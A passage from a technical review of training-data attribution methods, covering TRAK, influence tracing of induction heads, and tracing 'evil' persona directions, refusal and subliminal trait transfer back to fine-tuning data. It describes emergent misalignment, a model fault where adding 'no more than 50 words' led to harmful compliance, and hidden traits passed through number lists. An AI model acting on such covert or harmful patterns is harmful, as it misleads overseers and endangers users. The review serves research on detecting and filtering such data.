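$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^\top\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient of image $i$, the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all the training images, and $1-p_i$ is the error that remains on image $i$. Park and colleagues point out that an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix leads to the same estimate.

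Suppose three training images have shortened gradients $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and remaining errors 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For a query with $\phi = (1,1)$, their scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the second image were missing and the error on the first stayed the same, the first would score 0.4. An image's score therefore shrinks as more images push the weights in the same direction.

Finally, TRAK averages scores over several models and removes noise by setting small scores to zero and shrinking the rest. Park and colleagues train each model on a different random subset of the data, partly to cope with duplicated or redundant examples. In their tests on image classifiers and a language model, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as the approach that trains thousands of models, while using on average less than a hundredth of the computation.

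According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's linear approximation preserves most of the ranking of training examples, but its random projection damages the ranking if it shortens the gradients too much. In one experiment, TRAK picked the correct top training example 68% of the time with gradients of length 1,350 and 26% of the time with length 450. Such errors matter less for removing thousands of high-scoring images than for finding the single most important one.

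### Removing ten thousand images

Konz and colleagues averaged each training image's score over all the validation images. For the snake probe, the top images showed whole snakes in deeper layers and snake-like textures in an early layer. For the frequency probe, the top images included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and fur in front of a smooth background.

The researchers then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images for a concept, retrained the networks and trained new probes. Even with 10,000 images removed, about 8% of the data, the probes were as accurate as before, including sparse probes, which are limited to a few of the layer's activations. Konz and colleagues conclude that removing the images changed neither where the concept is in the network nor how sparsely a probe can read it. In their view, a concept's origins are diffuse, meaning that many images contribute and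 no small group is essential.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the researchers measured the effect of removal in only one layer, so they could not have seen the concept move to another. The frequency probes also had only 20 validation images, each worth five percentage points, so they could not have detected a small effect.

The scores also varied little between examples. Konz and colleagues acknowledge that if all examples matter about equally, removing some of them will do little. But the method may have contributed to this lack of variation. More than 98% of the validation images came from classes other than snakes, so the average score mostly reflects how much an image helps the probe classify other images as "not a snake". All 20 networks also used the full training set rather than the random subsets that Park and colleagues recommend for redundant data.

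The probe may also explain the result. Its training images stayed the same, so it still learned from labelled snakes even if some snake images had been removed from the network's training data. A network never shown a snake might still represent scales, lizards and long thin shapes, and a probe could combine these into a usable snake direction. Konz and colleagues do not say how many of the 10,000 removed images were snakes. The full training set had about 2,200 snake images, and removing exactly those would have been a more informative test.

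### From a concept to an attention head

Chen and colleagues avoid the probe's training problem by measuring what a unit does. For each unit, a researcher has to supply a metric that shows when it has formed, its weights, and a function $f$ that measures how well it works.

For an induction head, the metric uses random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once. For each token in the second copy, it measures how much attention the head puts on the token that followed it in the first copy. The score is about 0.1 before the head forms and 0.4 to 0.5 afterwards. The researchers look for influential texts in the training steps between those two points.

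The function $f$ is how strongly the head's own output raises the score of the correct next token in such repeated sequences. The influence of a training text $z$ is then the usual influence function, restricted to the head's weights $\theta_h$:

$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top\; \hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\; \nabla_{\theta_h}\ell(z)$$

Here $\hat H_{\theta_h}$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian for these weights alone. An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices together determine where the head attends, so Chen and colleagues treat them as one block. The value and output matrices determine what information it moves, and each forms a block of its own. The three blocks give three scores, which the researchers add up:

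$$I_h(z) = I_{QK}(z) + I_V(z) + I_O(z)$$

The restriction makes the calculation feasible but leaves out a text's indirect effects. For example, a text can affect an induction head by changing the previous-token head that the induction head depends on. Chen and colleagues traced previous-token heads separately, using only the query and key matrices, and defined $f$ as the average attention to the preceding token.

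They applied the method to the four smallest Pythia models, which they retrained from scratch to save checkpoints more often. They scored every text sequence in the window because a sample might have missed rare but important ones.

| Model size (weights) | Window (training steps) | Sequences scored | Top sequences repeated | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
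| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 9.8% |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 12.2% |

These figures are for induction heads. Chen and colleagues say the selected texts make up at most 10% of the samples, which is true of the window for every experiment except repetition in the largest model. In that model, they removed 80,000 sequences, or 9.8%.

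### The retraining tests

For the retraining tests, Chen and colleagues kept the original settings, random seeds and data order. To remove a text, they blocked its gradient so it could not change the weights. To repeat texts, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step.

Removing the top texts delayed or weakened the target head in all four models, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had little effect. Results were similar for induction heads and previous-token heads. This is stronger evidence than Konz and colleagues had, because the intervention produced a visible change and the random texts provided a comparison.

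To test whether any repetitive text would have worked as well, Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected texts, matched for subject area and for how predictable the text was. This set sped up the induction head less than the texts their method had chosen. A version of the method that scored only where the head attends, and ignored what it copies, also did worse.

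They also checked that the metric reflects something the model uses. In the 14-million-weight model, they switched the head off and measured how far the correct token's score fell on a copying task. Repetition and removal changed this drop the same way they had changed the attention score.

### Repetitive text and what it teaches

The highest-ranked texts for induction heads were full of repetition. They included program code, LaTeX, XML files that define terminal colours, database records that repeat the same long entry, and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

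It makes sense that such texts would help. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes repetition by its frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text, and its reliability, how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. If four of ten tokens are repeats and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. A long XML file would score high on both, so a model that learned to copy would make many fewer errors on it.

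Among texts with positive influence scores, the top 10% accounted for up to half of their total influence. In the smallest model, induction heads shared many of their top texts with each other and far fewer with other kinds of heads. When Chen and colleagues repeated or removed the top texts for one induction head, the other induction heads changed too. These texts therefore seem to support copying in general more than any one head.

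The heads were less stable in the largest Pythia model. During an intervention, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose, which suggests that the mechanism had shifted to those heads. A researcher who followed only the first head could wrongly conclude that the texts had destroyed the mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also tried to capture the useful structure in artificial text. They gave the 2,000 top texts from the smallest model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which described about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new examples. The researchers then inserted these examples into the training data of all four models and measured the induction score at the end of the training interval.

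| Model size (weights) | Synthetic texts inserted | Score without them | Score with them | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

This supports the idea that structure matters more than subject matter, since the generated texts kept only the patterns of the originals. But patterns from the largest model's own top texts raised its score by just 2.6%. Chen and colleagues emphasise that patterns from a small model work on a large one. The gap also suggests that the result may depend heavily on which patterns the process happens to extract.

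Synthetic text was most useful in small amounts. In the smallest model, 12,500 or 25,000 synthetic texts worked better than the same number of top-ranked natural texts, but 100,000 worked worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic texts were too similar to one another at that scale.

### Steady influence and a sudden change

Induction heads form quickly, but Chen and colleagues found that the texts influencing their formation were spread evenly over the window, not clustered just before the change.

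They also tested whether texts from different points in training were interchangeable. In the smallest model, they replaced the influential texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with those from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked much better than random texts. In another run, they blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the texts in the window, and the head's score still rose noticeably.

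They propose that the push towards an induction head builds up steadily, and the head forms when the push reaches a threshold. Influential texts make the head form sooner because each one adds more push.

The results fit this explanation, but they test it less directly than they may seem to. Pythia's training texts are shuffled, so repetitive documents appear at a roughly constant rate whatever the model is doing. Shuffling would therefore produce an even spread of influential texts. The replacement test shows that texts from different times have the same effect when the model reads them at the same step. Testing whether the model is equally receptive at every step would require keeping the texts the same and varying when the model reads them.

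The result of the test with 95% of the texts blocked also has a simple explanation. Random blocking removes influential and uninfluential texts at the same rate, so about 5,000 of the 100,000 most influential texts would remain, and the head could still be learning from those.

### Pace and existence

Models trained with the top texts removed or repeated eventually reached induction scores similar to those of models trained on the unaltered data. Chen and colleagues present the removal experiments as a test of whether the texts are necessary, but the head still formed without them, only later. The higher scores with synthetic data probably also reflect earlier formation, since the researchers measured them at the end of a short interval.

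The accumulation explanation predicts this delay. Suppose each training step adds one unit of push toward forming the head, and the head forms at 500 units. If researchers remove texts that supply half of the push, the head forms after 1,000 steps instead of 500. Someone who checked both models only at step 5,000 would find the head in each and might conclude that the texts had no effect.

This may have happened with the snakes. Konz and colleagues measured the concept only once, after their networks had stopped improving, so they could have missed a delay. Their finding of diffuse origins is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding of concentrated influence. A small share of the data can have much of the influence on how a representation forms, even if the rest would have been enough to form it later.

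But removing enough data can determine whether a head forms. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained two-layer language models with 3 million weights and changed how much individual tokens counted in training. To find the tokens most closely tied to induction, they estimated how the attention heads would respond if a token counted slightly more. The tokens they found were largely repetitions of earlier text. When these tokens counted for nothing throughout training, induction heads hardly formed. When they counted four times as much as usual, the heads formed sooner and were stronger, and a model often had three instead of one or two.

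In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights. For one model, they left out the loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of all training tokens. After training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever passed a matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. At step 5,000, it was 13.3% accurate at repetition, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a model trained without the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

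These experiments show why removing a tenth of the texts only delays the formation of induction heads. Repetition occurs throughout ordinary text, so the model can learn the same pattern from the remaining documents. The same problem arises with two duplicate documents, except that here the whole corpus contains partial substitutes. No particular group of texts is the origin of induction heads in the sense of being necessary for them to form, but repeated text as a whole is close to necessary.

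### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its input to improve its later predictions, without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major role in this ability in general, not just in literal copying. The heads and the ability appear at about the same time in training, but that could be coincidence or the result of a common cause.

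Chen and colleagues used their interventions to test the link. They measured in-context learning by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50, on average. When they repeated the top texts for induction heads, both the heads and this measure improved, and when they removed the texts, the measure got worse. They describe the result as direct causal evidence but concede that other factors could be involved.

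One such factor is the data itself. The researchers changed the training texts, and repetitive texts may teach a model several ways of using its context. The experiment shows that the texts affect both the heads and the measure, but not that they affect the measure only through the heads.

The measure is a bigger problem. Şahin and colleagues examined a close variant, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In their ordinary model it improved suddenly, as in earlier work, while in the model without the copying signal it seemed to get worse over training. But when they looked only at tokens that the model could not have predicted by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. So the measure mostly reflects copying, and stronger copying heads should be expected to raise it.

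Şahin and colleagues also tested the models on 34 tasks in which the answer has to come from outside the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model has to answer "Cairo". The ordinary model got 20.6% right on average, and the model without the copying signal got 19.5%. In some tasks, the right answer appeared by chance among the examples, where a model could copy it. With those cases excluded, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the model without the copying signal scored 22.1%. The two models acquired the ability at about the same time.

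The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, although two more runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and some weak matching heads remained. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from examples in its prompt without strong induction heads.

One reason may be that models have more than one way to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words instead of single tokens and supports tasks such as translating a word. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Chen and colleagues' texts therefore clearly affect copying from context, but the wider claim about in-context learning remains unproven.

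### What the researcher has to name first

Both methods require prior knowledge of what is being traced. Konz and colleagues needed labelled images of snakes to trace the origin of the network's snake direction. Chen and colleagues didn't need a labelled dataset, but they used existing knowledge of induction heads to choose the metric, the function $f$ and the part of training to search. A researcher who didn't know what an attention head does would have no such basis for these choices.

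Sparse autoencoder features reduce the problem a little, because a researcher can use a feature's activation as $f$ without knowing what the feature represents, but must still choose a feature and some inputs that activate it. In a preliminary test on two features of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Chen and colleagues found that the top training texts for one feature were full of LaTeX formulas, and those for the other had many line breaks. They did not retrain the model to check either result.

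Chen and colleagues also applied the method to induction heads in two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B. The top-scoring texts included alphabetical word lists, strings of usernames, numbered television episodes and tables of months. They suggest that larger models respond to more abstract repetition, but they base this on reading selected examples. Scoring the texts for the 7B model took 384 GPU-hours, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia model. The main obstacle to testing the suggestion is that retraining such a large model without those texts would take much more computation.

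## Tracing internal directions to fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does a particular job. Representations are easier to trace to fine-tuning data than to pretraining data. A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand examples, all of them known, so researchers can score every example and retrain the model many times. They can also compare the model from just before fine-tuning with the finished one to see what changed.

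A direction that matters after fine-tuning may have formed before it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from checkpoints throughout pretraining and used them to steer the model after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. Even directions from early in pretraining worked. For such traits, the fine-tuning data can explain why a direction became stronger or weaker, but not why the model has it.

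### A direction as the query

Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect, so further training alone doesn't explain it. One proposed explanation is that the model already has a direction for something like an "evil" persona, and that strengthening it lowers the loss on all the bad examples at once. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activation shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on evaluation prompts, which fits this explanation.

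An ordinary influence function would start from one harmful answer and look for the training examples behind it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, object that the top-ranked examples then tend to share the answer's wording. Their query is instead a direction $v$, which can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. If $a(x)$ holds the activations at a chosen layer, the direction's strength on the input $x$ is $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$, and the influence of a training example $z$ on it is

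$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

(Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign.) The method still needs test inputs, for which Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that another language model rated highest for the trait.

In one of these answers, to a question about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the SAE features active on them. The ordinary influence function gave its highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they used the "evil" direction as the query instead, the top groups were about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

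### From influence to projection

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive a much faster score from it by simplifying the formula in stages.

They begin by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations on $z$, and let $J_x$ and $J_z$ be the tables of how the activations on $x$ and $z$ change with each weight. By the chain rule,

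$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top M g, \qquad M = J_x J_z^\top$$

The weights above the chosen layer drop out because they don't affect $a(x)$. The matrix $M$ determines how much a change that suits $z$ carries over to $x$. Setting $M$ to the identity as well leaves $-v \cdot g$.

Moving the activations along $-g$ lowers the loss on $z$. The last stage replaces $-g$ with something easier to measure. For a prompt $p$, it takes the activations on the training response $y$ and subtracts those on $y'$, the response the model would have written itself:

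$$v \cdot \bigl(a(p, y) - a(p, y')\bigr)$$

This score is the projection difference, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The Vector Filter, $v \cdot a(p,y)$, is simpler still because it leaves out the model's own response.

Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description is generous, because the last stage rests on an analogy and setting $M$ to the identity discards a lot of information, including how closely the training example and the test input are related. In a single linear layer, $M$ is the identity multiplied by the inner product of the two inputs, which was 4 for the truck and the car. If the inner product were 0, training on $z$ would have no effect on $x$, but the simplified score would be the same.

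Both scores need only the model from before fine-tuning, so developers can use them to flag data before training on it. Subtracting the projection of the model's own response can change how the data ranks. Suppose one training response has a projection of 3 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own response to the same prompt has a projection of 2.8. Another training response has a projection of 2, and the model's own response has a projection of 0. The Vector Filter ranks the first training response higher, even though the model already writes similar responses and has little to learn from it. The projection difference ranks the second higher, because its difference is 2 and the first's is 0.2.

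Flagging an example before training predicts its effect but can't account for the other data in the run, such as a hundred near-copies of the same example. Even so, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the work on persona vectors found strong correlations between the projections of training data and the resulting changes in behaviour.

### Filtering and retraining

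Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tuned it again from the start. A language model then rated the answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

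Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of the examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* reports scores of about 1% after training on the full dataset and 10% after training on the selected part. The faster scoring methods did well when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, as with opinions and medical advice. The Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, as expected, because it ignores how a training example relates to the test input.

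| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the two slower methods don't include preparing the inverse Hessian. The methods' ranking also varied. For the sycophancy trait, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

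It is less clear that the direction itself explains the advantage over ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues' influence functions started from at most a few answers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) built a richer query without any direction. They collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer by how much more misaligned it was than the average answer to its question. This cancels what all the answers have in common, such as being in English. Neither team compared the two kinds of query directly.

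Paulo and colleagues also used a more demanding dataset, in which all 5,900 examples were wrong career advice. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on it, 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. They then trained 12 models with different random seeds for each way of filtering the data. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. When they kept only 5% of the examples, the rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which ones they kept.

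Some of these differences come from how well the model learned the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data also gave bad advice less often within the training domain, slightly under 80% of the time compared with about 95%. Scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but less than the second model's own scores did. The influence of a piece of bad advice therefore depends partly on the model, and a reader can't judge it from the text alone.

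In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues used data that was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998. EK-FAC scored 0.917, but filtering with it changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Measuring how well an attribution method separates good examples from bad ones is therefore a poor substitute for retraining the model.

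### Data from ordinary post-training

Models built to misbehave may be too easy a test for tracing methods. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, so a method that works on such a model could fail on one trained on varied data.

Kowal and colleagues therefore also used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The simplest method, the Vector Filter, gave the best result. Fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that this method ranked safest, the model also reached 67 on instructions, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence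 functions on very small selections, but better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data. All the "evil" scores were low, so the experiment is stronger evidence about selecting small, effective training sets than about preventing serious misbehaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri studied a naturally occurring fault in OLMo 2 7B. After one stage of post-training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". This stage used 378,341 pairs of responses, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For prompts that triggered the fault, Xiao and Aranguri took the activations on the model's response after this stage, subtracted those on its response before the stage, and averaged the differences into a direction. They then ranked the training pairs by the cosine between this direction and each pair's own difference in activations,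 preferred minus rejected.

Removing 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78%, to 1.7% of all responses. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method that also filtered less effectively. Reading the data revealed pairs in which an automated grader had chosen a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused.

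### Attributing a formula for refusal

Refusal may depend on many features at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, fit a small formula that predicts when a model refuses and then ask how each training example would change the formula. They chose 75 of the 12,288 SAE features in the tenth layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all with different average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Let $X$ hold these activations for thousands of prompts, and let $Y$ hold the log-probability that the model starts its answer with "I can't". Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives

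$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

Each entry of $W$ is one feature's coefficient. To score a training pair (a prompt and a response), the researchers take a single gradient step on it and measure the changes $\Delta X$ in the activations and $\Delta Y$ in the log-probabilities. The coefficients then change by approximately

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\bigl(\Delta X^\top Y + X^\top \Delta Y - \Delta U\, W\bigr)$$

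where $\Delta U$ is the change in $U$ that follows from $\Delta X$. The formula separates two effects of training on the pair: the model may represent the prompts differently, or it may become more or less likely to refuse prompts that it represents as before. The overall score of a pair is the inner product of $\Delta W$ and $W$.

Habibi and colleagues scored 200 pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Individual pairs often affected features unrelated to their content. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as intended, but it also strengthened the link between refusal and questions about religious and ethnic groups, and pushed a feature for copyright requests towards compliance.

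These are effects on the formula, which describes the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted refusal with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On harmful prompts alone, split evenly between refusals and compliance, its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A feature's coefficient can also be negative even if the feature carries no information about refusal, because the regression has no constant term, log-probabilities are never positive and feature activations are never negative. For example, if a feature had an activation of 1 on every prompt and the log-probability were always $-2$, its unpenalised coefficient would be $-2$. This complicates the interpretation of the largest coefficients, most of which are negative. Habibi and colleagues interpret these negative values partly as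 gaps in the model's safety training. Refusal rates independently support this interpretation for the feature on religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% overall.

As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the model with and without the pairs whose main effect fell on the wrong features. They selected the pairs to remove either by an automatic rule or by human review. A language model judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

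| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Automatic removal | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Almost all of the gain came with human review. Habibi and colleagues did not remove an equal number of random pairs for comparison, and they used a single seed. The removal also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers, which alone could have made the model refuse less often.

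### Which words of a document mattered

Grosse and colleagues had already split an influence score by token, which is possible because a language model's loss on a text is a sum over its tokens. In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) argue that neighbouring words are strongly correlated, so a token's score also reflects its context. Their method scores SAE features first, then words.

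They insert a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of a fine-tuned model. For one training example, let $r$ be the list of feature activations, and let $G(r)$ be the gradient of the training loss for the weights above that layer. The test question supplies a fixed vector $s$, the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the test loss. The influence of feature $j$ is then

$$I_j = -\,r_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\bigl(s \cdot G(r)\bigr)$$

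An inactive feature has $r_j = 0$ and scores zero. Because $s \cdot G(r)$ is a single number, one more backward pass gives the scores of all the features. In practice, this is 10 to 20 times faster than computing them one by one. The method then assigns each feature's score to the words on which the feature is active.

In one example, a model answered a question about why the constellation Orion appears to change position in the sky. The most influential training example was a question about when the Earth's rotation makes the stars appear to move, and the highest-scoring words included "Earth rotating" and "on its axis". The match is sensible, though an ordinary text search might have found it too.

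In a broader test, Yu and colleagues switched off up to 200 features while the models answered questions. Switching off the most influential features did more damage than switching off the most active, the most frequent or random ones. This shows that the finished models depend on these features, but showing that particular words in a training document mattered would require retraining. Like Pfahler and Morik's method, this one holds the layers below fixed, so it can't show how a feature arose.

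### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, a reader can see some connection between the influential data and the behaviour. But a reader can see none in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

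Cloud and colleagues also proved that if student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. On this account, the content of the data hardly matters. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear in the student's behaviour, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it often doesn't. LoRA, a common way to save memory in fine-tuning, freezes each weight matrix and trains only a small correction, whose rank limits how complex it can be. In the open models that Nief, Fu and colleagues tested, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public.

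Earlier work traced much of the teacher's effect on the student to divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Blocking the training signal from these tokens largely prevented the transfer, so on that evidence an attribution method should rank them highest. If every list of numbers instead moved the student slightly towards the teacher, the influence would be spread over the whole dataset, and the best explanation would be where the data came from.

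In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models, with three animals per model and several gradient-based scores. EK-FAC was the most reliable. In Qwen2.5-3B with dogs as the target, training on the top-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. With elephants, the ranking was much less informative. Scores were worse for whole lists of numbers than for single tokens, and EK-FAC's list scores were indistinguishable from chance for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Divergence tokens mostly worked better than EK-FAC at the token level, but finding them requires other teachers for comparison.

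Even where the ranking is right, reading the top-ranked documents would not reveal the trait, because they are lists of numbers and nothing in them suggests dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues could compute the scores only because they already knew which animal to put in the query. A ranking also cannot identify something that all the examples share. Nief and colleagues found that much of the effect in a Qwen model depended on the word "Qwen" in the standard instructions included with every training example. When they switched off the LoRA correction at that word alone, the student's preference largely disappeared.

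Studying the weights can be more revealing than reading the documents. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, had one teacher produce datasets for several different tasks and fine-tuned the same base model on each. The trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, while the skills needed vary from task to task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ the matrix of how the changes vary around it, their estimate of the trait's direction in the space of weights is proportional to

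$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose fine-tuning on three datasets moves the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 8, 2 and 8 along a skill direction. The average change, $(1, 6)$, points mostly along the skill direction. Dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives about 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction. Egan and colleagues then amplify the change along this estimated direction until the model mentions the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

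This method recovered the animal preferences without any labels for them. But it requires several datasets from the same teacher, and it returns a direction even if there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge what the exaggerated model is doing. It also doesn't identify which numbers transmitted the trait.

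## When in training an event matters

Most attribution methods give each training example one score for all of training. TracIn, for instance, adds up an example's effects at a series of checkpoints. But Lee and colleagues argue that if a model learns in stages, the same example can help at one stage and hurt at another. In their illustration, data that helps a model learn what a dog is may later make it worse at telling poodles from terriers.

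Suppose that training on a photograph of a dog lowers a model's loss on a photograph of a cat by 0.3 while the model is learning to recognise animals. Later, while the model is learning to separate cats from dogs, training on the same dog photograph raises that loss by 0.3. The effects sum to zero over the whole run, the same total as for a photograph that never had any effect. That total is correct, but it hides how the dog photograph affected the formation of the model's representation of cats at each stage.

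Lee and colleagues suggest that this kind of cancellation may be a weakness of TracIn and SOURCE, though they don't measure how often it happens. The weakness comes from summing influence over training. TracIn computes a separate term for each checkpoint, so a researcher can report the terms separately instead of adding them up. Lee and colleagues measure influence afresh at each checkpoint and study how it changes, an approach they call stagewise data attribution.

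### A covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

The classical influence function assumes a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of training has not reached. The alternative is the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to single checkpoints of neural networks. It replaces the one set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights, in which weights with a lower training loss are more likely:

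$$p_\beta(\theta) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k \beta_k\, \ell(z_k,\theta)\Bigr)\,\varphi(\theta)$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the importance of example $k$, normally 1, and $\varphi$ describes which weights were plausible before any data. The influence of example $i$ on a query $f$ is the rate at which the average of $f$ changes as $\beta_i$ rises. Raising $\beta_i$ makes weights with a high loss on example $i$ less likely, and the other probabilities adjust so that the total stays at one. Differentiating gives one term for each of these effects:

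$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_i}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = -\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_i] + \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, f)$$

The Bayesian influence is therefore minus the covariance between the example's loss and the query. If the query is also a loss, and weights that give a low loss on the example tend to give a low loss on the query too, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. Training more on the example would then lower the loss on the query.

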